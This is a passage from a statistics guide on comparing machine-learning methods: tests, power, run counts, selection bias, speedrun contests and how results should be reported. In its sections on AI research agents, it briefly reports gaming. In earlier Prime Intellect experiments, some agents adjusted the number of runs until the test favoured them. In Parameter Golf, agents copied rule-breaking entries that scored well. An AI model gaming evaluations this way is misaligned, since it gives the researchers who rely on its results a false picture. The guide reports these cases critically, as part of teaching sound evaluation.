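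This supports the paper's advice to avoid the bootstrap below 20 runs. Krishnamachari makes the bootstrap the default and prefers t-intervals only below about eight runs. That limit is too low, because the same calculation gives 11 per cent with eight pairs.

In their later guide, Colas and colleagues measured how often each test gave wrong results on small samples drawn from mathematical distributions and from 192 runs each of the algorithms SAC and TD3. Welch's test was the most reliable, although its false-positive rate rose to about 10 per cent when one method's scores were skewed. They therefore suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when the distribution is uncertain.

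The Mann–Whitney test performed poorly when it compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one that had the same median. Adding runs made this worse, because the test became better at detecting that one method's scores tended to be higher, even though the medians were equal.

Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, having found many false positives with fewer than five. This contradicts the theory, since an exact test's false-positive rate cannot exceed the threshold when the methods are interchangeable. The likely cause is that their test was not exact. They report that it detected a difference of half a standard deviation 30 per cent of the time with two runs of each method, and 12 per cent with three. The table of smallest p-values shows that an exact test cannot reach 0.05 with either number of runs, so its power would be zero.

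Their program probably treats arrangements that tie with the observed one as less extreme, which would give the most extreme arrangement a p-value of zero. With three runs of each method, that mistake alone produces 10 per cent false positives. The warning therefore seems to apply to this program and not to permutation tests in general. Permutation tests do have a weakness when two methods have equal means but different spreads. The methods are then not interchangeable, so the guarantee no longer covers a claim about means.

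### How many runs a difference requires

Many experiments are too small for any of these tests to work well. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) reports on 18 reinforcement-learning papers from a 2022 conference, all of which used a common set of simulated robots. Eleven of the papers relied on three to five runs, and only three relied on more than ten.

The number of runs follows from the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. For 80 per cent power at the 0.05 threshold, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 are needed to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 ensure that chance leaves 80 per cent of results above it. Since 2.8² is about 7.85, a paired comparison requires

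n ≈ 7.85 s²/Δ² + 2 pairs,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. An unpaired comparison requires

n ≈ 7.85 (σ_A² + σ_B²)/Δ² + 1 runs of each method.

The additions of 2 and 1 allow for the uncertainty in the estimated spread. For 90 per cent power, 10.5 replaces 7.85.

The differences in the ten-score table have a variance of 0.415. To detect a true lead of 0.5 points, the researcher needs 7.85 × 0.415/0.25 + 2, or about 15 pairs, which is 30 runs. The variances of A and B add up to 5.25, so an unpaired experiment would need about 165 runs of each method, or 330 in total.

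This advantage depends on the correlation of 0.92 between the two columns. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences would be 2.63 and the researcher would need about 85 pairs.

| True lead of B | Pairs at correlation 0.92 | Pairs at correlation 0.5 | Unpaired runs of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 | 23 | 42 |
| 0.5 points | 15 | 85 | 165 |
| 0.25 points | 54 | 330 | 660 |

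Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With the ten runs available, the smallest lead the researcher could detect with 80 per cent power is about 1.1 points if the runs are paired and 3.3 points if they are not.

The figures for pairs also assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from repeated splits of one data set are not. If each test set holds a fifth of the data, Nadeau and Bengio's correction keeps the standard error above 0.32 points however many splits the researcher adds. Even with a thousand splits, the test would have less than 80 per cent power to detect a lead of less than about 0.9 points across new data sets. The researcher would need more data to detect such a lead reliably.

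Simulated results agree well with the unpaired formula. The table shows the power Colas and colleagues measured for Welch's test on normally distributed scores. The difference between methods is in units of one method's standard deviation.

| True difference | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 20 runs each | 50 runs each | Runs needed by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% | 69% | 64 |
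| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% | | 17 |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | | | 5 |

They advise about 100 runs for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. This is 50 per cent more than necessary, because they tried 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between. For SAC and TD3, which differed by 0.93 standard deviations, they report that 10 to 15 runs were enough, while the formula gives 19. Skewed scores may account for part of this gap. In their simulations with ten runs and a difference of one standard deviation, skew raised the power of Welch's test from 55 to 65 per cent.

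Small gains take many runs to confirm when training is noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates that each method needs about 100 seeds to detect a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 to detect a gain of 5. Both figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. The guide warns against using a different spread in this calculation, such as the variation in score from step to step within one run.

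Krishnamachari gives the paired formula as 8/(Δ/s)², without the small addition. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the result is 200 pairs, but a figure caption in the same tutorial gives the required number as nearly 80. With 80 pairs the power would be only about 42 per cent, so the formula is safer to use.

### Estimating the spread from a few runs

Both formulas need a standard deviation, which the researcher usually estimates from a small pilot experiment. *How Many Random Seeds?* shows that an estimate from five runs is on average 6 per cent too low and can easily be 40 per cent too low. In its example, a one-sided test needs 17 runs of each algorithm, but a researcher whose estimate is 40 per cent too low would calculate that seven are enough. With seven runs, the test's power would be a little under 50 per cent instead of 80.

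The ten scores have the same problem. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.39 to 1.85 points, around an estimate of 0.64. Detecting a lead of 0.5 points could therefore take from 7 to 110 pairs, and 15 is only the best guess.

A larger pilot helps, but it soon needs as many runs as the experiment itself. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds, and *How Many Random Seeds?* suggests at least 20. If a pilot of 20 pairs gave the same estimate of 0.64, the range would narrow to between 10 and 30 pairs, but the pilot would already be larger than the experiment it was meant to plan.

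Earlier runs of similar methods can also be used to estimate the variation between runs, with less new computation. Knopov and Shvai use public collections of trained models, one of which includes 128 configurations of a small image network with ten seeds each. A researcher with only a rough estimate can plan with a value near the upper end of the plausible range, or state the smallest difference that could be detected with the number of runs the budget allows.

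The difference Δ should not be taken from the pilot. In a second example, *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two variants of DDPG with five runs each. The second variant leads by 1,382 points of reward, but Welch's test gives p = 0.10. The paper then sets Δ to 1,382 and calculates that ten runs of each variant are enough. If luck had inflated the pilot's lead, ten runs would be too few to detect the true difference. The calculation assumes a one-sided test; a two-sided test would require 13 runs of each. With ten runs of each variant, Welch's test gave p = 0.004.

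When scores are far from normal, researchers can estimate power by simulation. Nugent and Deng did this for a task in which networks judge the angle of surfaces. Four runs of their method had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, and the fifth had a worst error of 44 degrees. They divided each method's five results by their geometric mean, then drew n of these values at random for their method and n for a baseline. They multiplied the baseline's values by 1.5 and applied the Mann–Whitney test. Over 4,000 repetitions, the test detected the difference 33 per cent of the time with five seeds, 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with 15.

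Unlike the formulas, this simulation accounts for the occasional bad run. But it estimates the noise from five runs, one of which happened to be bad. If none of the five had been bad, the estimated power would have been much higher.

### Adding runs after a failed test

Nugent and Deng ran the simulation after their experiment gave no clear result. On the surface task, the comparisons with three of the four baselines had p-values of 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15. They then trained 15 seeds and gave the lack of significance in the first comparison as their reason. With 15 seeds, the p-value was at most 0.002 against every baseline, and two of the runs had errors above 40 degrees.

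Testing again after a non-significant result can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 10 per cent with two tests at the 0.05 threshold. Here the second result remains significant after a simple correction, which doubles its p-value from 0.002 to 0.004. The correction is valid whether or not the 15 runs include the first five. Nugent and Deng disclosed the whole sequence of tests.

Two details weaken their case slightly. They repeated only the surface task, so 12 of the 13 successful comparisons were never retested. Their power calculation also explains less than it appears to, because the assumed ratio of 1.5 is close to the ratios they observed, and power calculated from the observed effect is almost always low when a test has failed. The simulation was more useful for choosing the size of the second experiment.

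The danger grows if the researcher tests after every few runs and stops at the first significant result. The rates below are for two equally good methods with normally distributed scores of known spread, when the researcher tests after each of several equally sized batches of runs.

| Number of tests, each at 0.05 | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
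| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Suppose the researcher had compared A and B with a paired t-test after every row from the third onwards, planning to stop once the p-value fell below 0.05. The p-values would have been 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, so the researcher would have stopped after the fifth row and reported 0.02. A researcher who had planned five rows would report the same p-value. But the first researcher had three chances to reach 0.05, and would have kept adding rows if the third test had failed, so the real false-positive rate is more than twice the stated one.

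The simplest remedy is to plan the extra test in advance and use a threshold of 0.025 for each of the two tests, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5 per cent. A sign-flip test needs at least seven pairs to produce a p-value that low. If nobody planned a second test, the researcher can treat the first runs as a pilot and test only new ones. Stopping early because the new method looks hopeless does not raise the false-positive rate, but the researcher may miss a real improvement.

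### Tests designed for repeated looks

Sequential tests, which are common in clinical trials, set stricter thresholds in advance so that the researcher can check the results several times. AdaStop adapts them to small samples of training runs. The researcher chooses a batch size N and a maximum number of batches K. After each batch, the program compares the observed difference in means with the differences obtained by swapping the methods' labels within each batch. If the observed difference is extreme enough, the test stops. Otherwise the researcher runs another batch, up to the maximum of K.

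Each look at the results may add at most α/K to the total error rate, where K is the maximum number of looks. With batches of five runs per method, at most six looks and α = 0.05, this limit is 0.0083, just above the smallest possible p-value of 0.0079. The test can therefore stop after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Later looks use all the scores so far and leave out arrangements of those scores that would have ended the test earlier.

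Mathieu and colleagues tried AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 runs that Colas and colleagues had published. With batches of four runs and at most five looks at the data, it detected the difference 82 per cent of the time and used 12 runs of each algorithm on average. By their reading of the earlier results, an experiment with a fixed number of runs needs 15 of each algorithm for 80 per cent power. AdaStop therefore saves about a fifth of the runs on average, but the researcher needs enough compute for 20 of each in case the test does not stop early.

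AdaStop saves the most runs when one method is clearly better. In another experiment, it needed only five runs to separate SAC from three other algorithms on the running task. When it found no difference between two algorithms, it used the full 30 runs of each. An optional rule for giving up earlier reduces that number, but Mathieu and colleagues have not yet proved theoretical guarantees for it.

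AdaStop's guarantee applies only when methods have identical score distributions, not just equal means. Mathieu and colleagues simulated comparisons between methods with equal means but different distributions, using batches of five and at most five looks. The false-positive rate rose to almost 10 per cent when one method's scores had two equal peaks, and to 20 per cent when one method usually scored slightly below its mean and occasionally far above it. Methods that sometimes fail completely show the reverse pattern, usually scoring slightly above their mean and occasionally far below it. For these methods, a stop signal from AdaStop is therefore weaker evidence of a better mean than the 5 per cent threshold suggests.

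Mathieu and colleagues recommend that N × K, the maximum number of runs per method, be at least 30. Their results for much smaller settings look unreliable. For example, they report 28 per cent power with one run per batch and at most four batches, even though swaps within four pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.125. A researcher who can run each method only five times therefore gains little from a sequential test, and would do better to fix the number of runs in advance and test once.

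## Picking winners from many short runs

Researchers often find a new method, B, by trying dozens of changes to the baseline, A, running each one briefly and keeping the best. Choosing B this way makes it look better than it is, even if every run was fair.

If a researcher tries 100 changes that have no effect and runs each one once, the scores differ only by chance. On average, the best score is still 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline's expected score. With A's standard deviation of 1.65 points, that is 4.1 points, almost four times B's lead.

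| Useless changes tried | Best single run, in standard deviations above the expected score | Chance of a false success at 0.05 | Chance of a false success at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% | 63% |
| 700 | 3.1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The last two columns assume that the researcher tests every change independently. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, where α is the significance threshold, so the chance of at least one false positive in n tests is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

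Selection also exaggerates changes that do work. Suppose the true effects of the changes are spread around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of σ, and both are normally distributed. The real share of the winner's apparent gain is then, on average,

τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If τ is half of σ, only a fifth of the measured gain is real. The best of 100 changes then looks 2.8σ better than the baseline but is about 0.56σ better.

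Picking the highest score also favours methods whose scores vary more between runs. If two methods have the same expected score but one varies twice as much, its best run will on average be twice as far above that score.

### Correcting the threshold or re-running the winner

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent. If B was the best of 20 variants that the researcher ran on the same five splits and seeds, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The paired t-test gave 0.02, which would no longer be significant.

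Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's but is less strict. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each one that passes. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 and only the first result passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. This suits a first screening, where accepting a few useless changes does little harm.

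When each test has only a few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can require many more. For 100 changes, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0005, and a sign-flip test needs at least 12 pairs to produce a p-value that low. Even if all the changes share the same 12 baseline runs, the experiment needs 1,212 runs.

Running the winner again takes much less compute. The researcher uses the 100 single runs only to choose a candidate, then trains that candidate and the baseline on six fresh seeds each and tests only the new scores. This adds 12 runs and needs no correction, because the new scores played no part in the choice. The estimated gain also avoids the exaggeration described above.

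If the researcher re-runs several finalists and again picks the best, some of the bias returns. With five equally good finalists and eight runs of each, the best mean is too high by an average of 0.4 times the standard deviation of a single run. Fresh seeds also don't correct for a change that happens to suit the validation cases, so the final comparison still needs test cases that the search never used.

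### The NanoGPT speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, applies such rules. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) requires every entry to use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and the same stream of web text, and to reach a validation loss of 3.28 or less. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.3 minutes in October 2025.

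Because the loss varies between runs, contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). This rule developed gradually, and a November 2024 copy of the rules, in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, only required a loss of 3.28 and suggested aiming for 3.278 to be safe.

The test compares the entry's average loss, m, with a fixed number:

t = (3.28 − m)/(s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the n losses. If s is 0.0013, four runs must average 0.0030 below the target to pass, eight runs 0.0014 and 20 runs 0.0007. A contestant who pays for more runs can therefore stop training slightly earlier.

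A significant result shows that the new recipe meets the target, but not that it is better than the old one. Suppose the old record's average loss was 3.276, slightly below the target. Training could have stopped a little sooner and still met the target, so a rival could take the record just by training the same recipe for less time. To compare the recipes, a researcher would give both the same training time and test the difference in loss.

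The listed rules also require no significance test for the running time, although some records differ very little. Record 28 took 2.812 minutes and record 27 took 2.817, a difference of 0.3 seconds. The organisers do re-run the baseline when conditions change. Record 21 first took 2.933 minutes, then 2.997 after a change in the timing rules and 3.014 with newer software. Without this re-timing, record 22, at 2.990 minutes, would have looked slower than record 21.

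The rules exempt entries from testing their loss if they only make the software faster, without changing what the model learns. Records 22 to 25 used this exemption. The holder of record 24 later tested the loss and found that records 23 and 24, and in all likelihood 22 and 25, averaged 3.281 and missed the target. Jordan suspects the cause was a change to some constants for storing the output layer in a low-precision format, made while re-timing record 21. Jordan had expected this change to improve the loss slightly, and let the four records stand.

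The contest also rewards trying many things. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an October 2025 account by a frequent record-holder, lists 16 improvements with estimated savings of 0.5 to 4 seconds each and recommends testing many ideas quickly over predicting which will work. This is sensible advice for finding improvements, but the more recipes a contestant tries, the more likely it is that one passes the test by luck. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 passes 1 per cent of the time, so a contestant who tries 100 such recipes has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The harm here is small because the winning recipe would still almost meet the target.

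### Fewest steps and smallest loss

A separate track of the contest compares optimisers. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The winner is the recipe that reaches the target loss in the fewest steps. Counting steps removes timing noise but ignores how long each step takes.

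Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran for eight weeks in 2026, compared models by their loss after ten minutes of training on eight H100s. The model and its code together had to fit into 16 megabytes.

| Contest | What is fixed | Score | Evidence required for a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Data, hardware, target loss | Time to reach the target | Average loss of 3.28 or less, at p below 0.01 |
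| Optimizer track | Data, model, target loss | Steps to reach the target | Average loss below the target by more than the noise |
| Parameter Golf | Data, hardware, training time, file size | Loss on unseen text | A gain of at least 0.005 over the record, at p below 0.01 |

Of the three, only Parameter Golf required evidence that a new entry was better than the old record. Its minimum gain of 0.005 nats (the unit of the losses above) also made it harder to set a record through repeated attempts, because a change with no effect would have to beat the whole margin by luck and also look significant. The drawback is that a real gain of 0.003 nats did not count until someone combined it with another improvement. The rules also warned that searching for lucky seeds could lead to disqualification, but they allowed contestants to tune settings over many runs.

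OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, most of whom used AI coding agents. The organisers independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Many submissions were small changes to the current leaders. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and developed it further. A search for the best score thus finds scoring errors as readily as good methods, and re-running a faulty entry on new seeds would only reproduce the fault.

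### Five-minute runs

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent edits the training program of a small language model. Each edited program trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the validation loss improves and otherwise restores the previous version. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

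Because every run lasts five minutes, the agent can change the network, the batch size and the optimiser and still compare versions by their results. As with any wall-clock budget, those results apply only to that GPU and that duration.

Keeping every single-run gain lets useless edits through. Suppose no edit has any effect and every run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three runs, and so on. The expected number of edits that the agent keeps is

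1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1),

which is about 6 for 700 edits. Fixing the seed does not necessarily prevent this, because an edit can change the course of training as much as a new seed would.

Under the same rule, the agent also rejects good edits. After 100 useless edits, the best score is about 2.5 standard deviations better than the recipe's true average. An edit with a real gain of one standard deviation then has only a 7 per cent chance of beating that score. The agent could avoid this by occasionally re-running the current recipe on fresh seeds and replacing its lucky score with the new average.

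Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 20 improvements under these assumptions. Karpathy also applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11 per cent faster. That is good evidence that the set works as a whole, but not that each change does. Kahn also mentions that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19 per cent gain after 37 experiments overnight. The best of 37 useless changes would look about 2.1 standard deviations better by chance, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much the score varied between runs.

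A researcher can find the useless edits in a successful recipe by removing them one at a time and retraining. Prime Intellect, an AI company, did this in its May 2026 project on the optimizer track, in which two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs. A thorough round of removals improved one agent's best recipe by about 20 steps, because some of the edits the agent had collected were making it worse. The agents rarely tried removing edits on their own. One of them also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which can make a good recipe look bad.

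### Agents that measured the noise

In August 2026 Prime Intellect published a larger study of the same track, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Agents built on 18 AI models received the training program and a tuned baseline but had no internet access. The study covers 153 campaigns, each a search by one agent on eight GPUs for up to eight days.

In the company's earlier experiments, some agents had adjusted the number of runs until the statistical test came out in their favour. This time, an agent claiming a record had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and achieve an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss equalled the target would pass by luck about once in 1,000 attempts. Over 100 such attempts, the chance of at least one false record is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if one attempt in 100 passed by luck.

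The baseline had qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the new test with its stricter margin. Comparing an agent's result with the published figure would therefore have put the agent at a 40-step disadvantage.

The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 campaigns, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on that estimate. These campaigns tended to rank near the top of the results, although stronger models may be better at both measuring noise and improving recipes. In 42 campaigns, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changed the loss slightly because of the GPU, but much less than changing the seed did.

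Several agents then compared recipes on the same seed. This pairing helps only if a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other.

The margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. The next table uses this value to show how often a recipe whose true loss is 0.001 lower than its rival's would appear worse when the two are run on unrelated seeds.

| Runs of each recipe | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better recipe looks worse |
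|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 6% |

The weaker agents often rejected an idea after one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. One agent, built on Grok 4.5, twice dropped a useful form of normalisation because of its own scaling errors. The stronger agents ran borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified the extra runs.

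They also returned to ideas that an earlier screening had rejected. An agent built on Opus 5 retuned one optimiser setting after the rest of the recipe had changed, and the new value led to a validated record. One built on Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made the loss worse alone but improved it together. One such late re-test saved 31 steps. By contrast, an agent built on Kimi K3 removed two parts of an earlier record recipe after a new normalisation had made them unnecessary. A screening result therefore applies only to the recipe used in the test, and later changes to that recipe can make a rejected idea useful or an accepted one unnecessary.

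The study also has a selection effect, because Prime Intellect started at least three campaigns for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. At that point, two campaigns with the same model and software typically differed by 54 steps. If the results are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three campaigns is on average 40 steps better than a typical one.

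Variation between campaigns of the same model matters little for large gaps but a lot for neighbouring ranks. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 24-hour results of 3,010 steps for Fable 5, 3,045 for Opus 5 and 3,234 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 is smaller than the usual difference between two campaigns of one model. Their final results are further apart, at 2,726 and 2,920 steps, but Fable 5's campaign lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's only 2.9.

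### Crediting only gains above the noise

An agent's procedure can also include these checks. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that tunes small networks for steering spacecraft. The program first trains a baseline on ten seeds to measure the standard deviation, σ. The agent then searches freely using single runs. Finally, the program re-runs the top few configurations on fresh seeds and accepts a result only if its average beats the baseline's by at least 2σ.

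This rule is strict: with ten runs per method and the same standard deviation σ for both, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.45σ, so a gain must be about 4.5 standard errors to pass. Very few useless changes would pass, but a real gain of 1σ would almost always fail too.

Re-running configurations changed the winner in both problems that Jain and Linares tried. In one, a spacecraft has to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and a lower score is better. The best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds. A configuration with a wider network averaged 0.38 and replaced it. In the other, the spacecraft has to reach a target point. The best single run missed by 0.094 metres, and the configuration chosen after re-running missed by an average of 0.101 metres.

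The baseline missed the target by 4 metres, so the gains over it were never in much doubt. The fresh seeds were more useful for choosing between finalists, but the baseline's noise is a poor unit for comparing them. The baseline's error had a standard deviation of 0.26 metres, compared with 0.007 for the final configuration. When the program removed the agent's edits one at a time, it treated any effect below half the baseline's standard deviation, or 0.13 metres, as no effect. Removing an edit could therefore more than double the final error and still count as having no effect. Removing four edits classed this way together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so Jain and Linares kept them. Measuring the spread again near the end of the search would have given a better threshold.

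### A good program or a good idea

When an AI agent writes the code, its programs for the same idea can differ in quality, and picking the best result favours the lucky ones. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much of a winning program's gain comes from its idea. They gave AI agents written descriptions of four ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as filtering out uninformative measurements or stopping training early. The descriptions left many details open.

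In the main experiment, agents wrote five programs for each idea on 18 tasks with tabular data. Ning and colleagues picked the idea with the best average and kept its best program. They then used new test data to compare that program with twelve new programs for the same idea. One kind of agent could call its language model only four times, while the other could read and edit files in a longer session. The table gives the average gain over the baseline in percentage points of accuracy, with penalties for programs that failed or did not follow the description.

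| What they measured | Limited agent | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Selected program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Less than a quarter of the apparent gain remained when agents implemented the idea again. The drop from the first row to the second comes partly from selection on one set of data, although the size of the training set also changed. The drop from the second row to the third is different, because the selected program did do better on new data. Anyone who reuses that program can expect to keep this advantage, which is usually not true of a lucky seed. Readers who write their own code from a paper's description of the idea may not get the same advantage.

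The size of this second drop is uncertain. Its 95 per cent intervals run from 0.08 to 0.82 points for the limited agent and from 0.05 to 1.12 for the other. A few tasks account for most of the drop, which was only about 0.03 points on the median task. Failed programs also contribute, since a selected program is already known to run. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that followed the description, the drop for the longer sessions was 0.33 points, and removing a single task reduced it to 0.01.

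The experiment also did not show that choosing ideas more carefully improves results. Ning and colleagues compared choosing an idea by the result of one program with choosing by the average of five, and choosing by the average of three with choosing by their maximum. After Holm's correction for the four tests, every p-value was at least 0.56.

The experiment suggests that, for these tasks, when testing an idea with a small budget, it is better to have an agent write another program from the same description than to train each program with a second seed. Between 69 and 83 per cent of the programs had the same accuracy on all three training seeds, so a second seed often added nothing. Writing and checking a program took only about three to four times as long as training it once. By the same kind of calculation that balances runs against test episodes, a second seed for each program would have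 been worthwhile only if writing and checking had taken at least about 10 times as long as training.

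## Stating the result: size, uncertainty and scope

After the final runs, the researcher has to turn the scores into a claim. For the ten scores, the claim "B significantly outperforms A (p = 0.02)" leaves out how large the gain is, how uncertain it is and where it applies.

### What to report

| What to report | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Every run's score, including failed runs | Readers cannot see a collapsed run or try another analysis |
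| The difference between the methods, with an interval | Readers cannot judge whether the gain is worth having |
| The unit of replication (what the researcher repeated) | Five runs can pass for thousands of test cases |
| The budget of each run | Extra computing time can pass for a better method |
| The tuning spent on each method | A longer search can pass for a better method |

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) urge researchers to publish the results of all runs so that others can analyse them later. Summaries can omit important information. For example, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) re-examined a text summarisation method in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* and found that the original paper had reported only the best of ten runs, without naming the seeds.

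The unit of replication is often much larger than a single test example. Williams compares classifiers that judge whether a particular mouse is visible in each second of video. The test set has 20,343 examples, but they come from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. Neighbouring seconds are nearly alike, so Williams averages within each combination and analyses the 176 averages.

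A results paragraph for the ten scores could read as follows. The budget and tuning figures are invented, like the scores.

> We trained A and B once on each of five random splits of one data set, using the same seed for both methods within a split. B's accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher on average, and the five differences were 0.6, 1.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.3 points. The 95% interval for further splits of these data is 0.3 to 1.9 points. For new data from the same source, it is −0.1 to 2.3 points after correction for overlap between splits. Before training, we chose 0.5 points as the smallest gain worth having, and these results do not rule out a smaller one. Every run took two GPU-hours. We chose each method's settings using 20 trials of 12 minutes each on separate data. No run failed, and we fixed the number of splits and the statistical test in advance. We have not tested other data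 sets, model sizes or budgets.

The paragraph gives two intervals because they apply to different claims. The splits are independent random divisions of one data set, so the ordinary paired interval is valid for further divisions of that data set. A claim about newly collected data needs the other interval, which allows for the cases that all five splits share.

### A gain large enough to matter

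A significant result is evidence that the difference is not zero, but a user needs to know whether it is large enough to justify switching. Suppose users would switch to B for a gain of at least 0.5 points. The paired interval of 0.3 to 1.9 excludes zero but includes gains smaller than 0.5. The data therefore support the claim that B is better on this data set, but they don't settle whether the gain is large enough for users to switch.

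The threshold depends on the application. Williams points out that one extra point of accuracy removes a fifth of the errors if the baseline is right 95 per cent of the time, but matters much less if it is right 75 per cent of the time. At A's accuracy of 72.2 per cent, a gain of 0.5 points removes just under 2 per cent of the errors. If B also took twice as long to train, users might reasonably want a larger gain.

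For scores without a natural scale, Williams mentions a default threshold of one tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. For the ten scores, that would be 0.06 points, which hardly anyone would care about. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, has a similar weakness because it divides the average difference by the same standard deviation. Here that gives 1.1/0.64 = 1.7. Values above 0.8 are usually considered large, but B's is high mainly because the paired differences vary so little.

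*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) shows a trivial difference becoming significant with more data. It compares two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement called AODE, on medical records of hepatitis patients. AODE led by only 0.2 points, but the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results to 0.048 with all 100.

Hagmann and colleagues give an example in which two significant results point in opposite directions. They trained the language model BART to summarise news articles, with and without the fine-tuning method R3F. On a measure of word overlap with human summaries, the best R3F model scored 44.41 and the best baseline 44.09, with p below 0.0001. The difference was only a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. When they then included all 30 combinations of settings and seeds in their search, R3F averaged 42.21 and the baseline 44.15, again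 with p below 0.0001.

Despite the reversal, the first comparison still applies to users who tune carefully. One of the three regularisation strengths in the search did worse than the others, and anyone who tuned the method would drop it. The second comparison applies to users who pick one of the listed settings at random.

### Bayesian comparison with a practical threshold

Benavoli and colleagues propose replacing significance tests with a Bayesian analysis. The researcher first chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, Benavoli and colleagues use one percentage point either way. The researcher also chooses a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each difference is before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each difference is after the experiment.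 If at least 95 per cent of the posterior lies inside the region, the methods count as practically equivalent. If at least 95 per cent lies beyond one end of the region, one method counts as practically better. Otherwise the result is undecided. Williams recommends the same approach.

The calculation is short if the differences are normally distributed and the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value of the true difference Δ over any other. The posterior is then a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the observed mean and scaled by its standard error. For the ten scores, the probability that Δ exceeds 0.5 points is

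P(T > (0.5 − 1.1)/0.288) = P(T > −2.08) = 0.947,

where T follows the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The last column of the table uses the standard error of 0.43 points that corrects for overlapping splits.

| True difference | Further splits of these data | New data from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| B better by more than 0.5 points | 94.7% | 88% |
| Less than 0.5 points either way | 5.0% | 11% |
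| A better by more than 0.5 points | 0.3% | 1% |

Even the first column is just under 95 per cent, so the comparison is undecided under the rule. Reporting the probabilities is more useful than reporting that result.

With only five pairs, these figures depend so much on the prior that two reasonable people can reach quite different conclusions from the same scores. Under a flat prior, a gain of 30 points is as plausible as a gain of 0.3, although most changes to a good baseline achieve little. A sceptic might instead use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, under which about two thirds of true differences are smaller than half a point. This lowers the probability that B is better by more than 0.5 points from 95 per cent to roughly 75.

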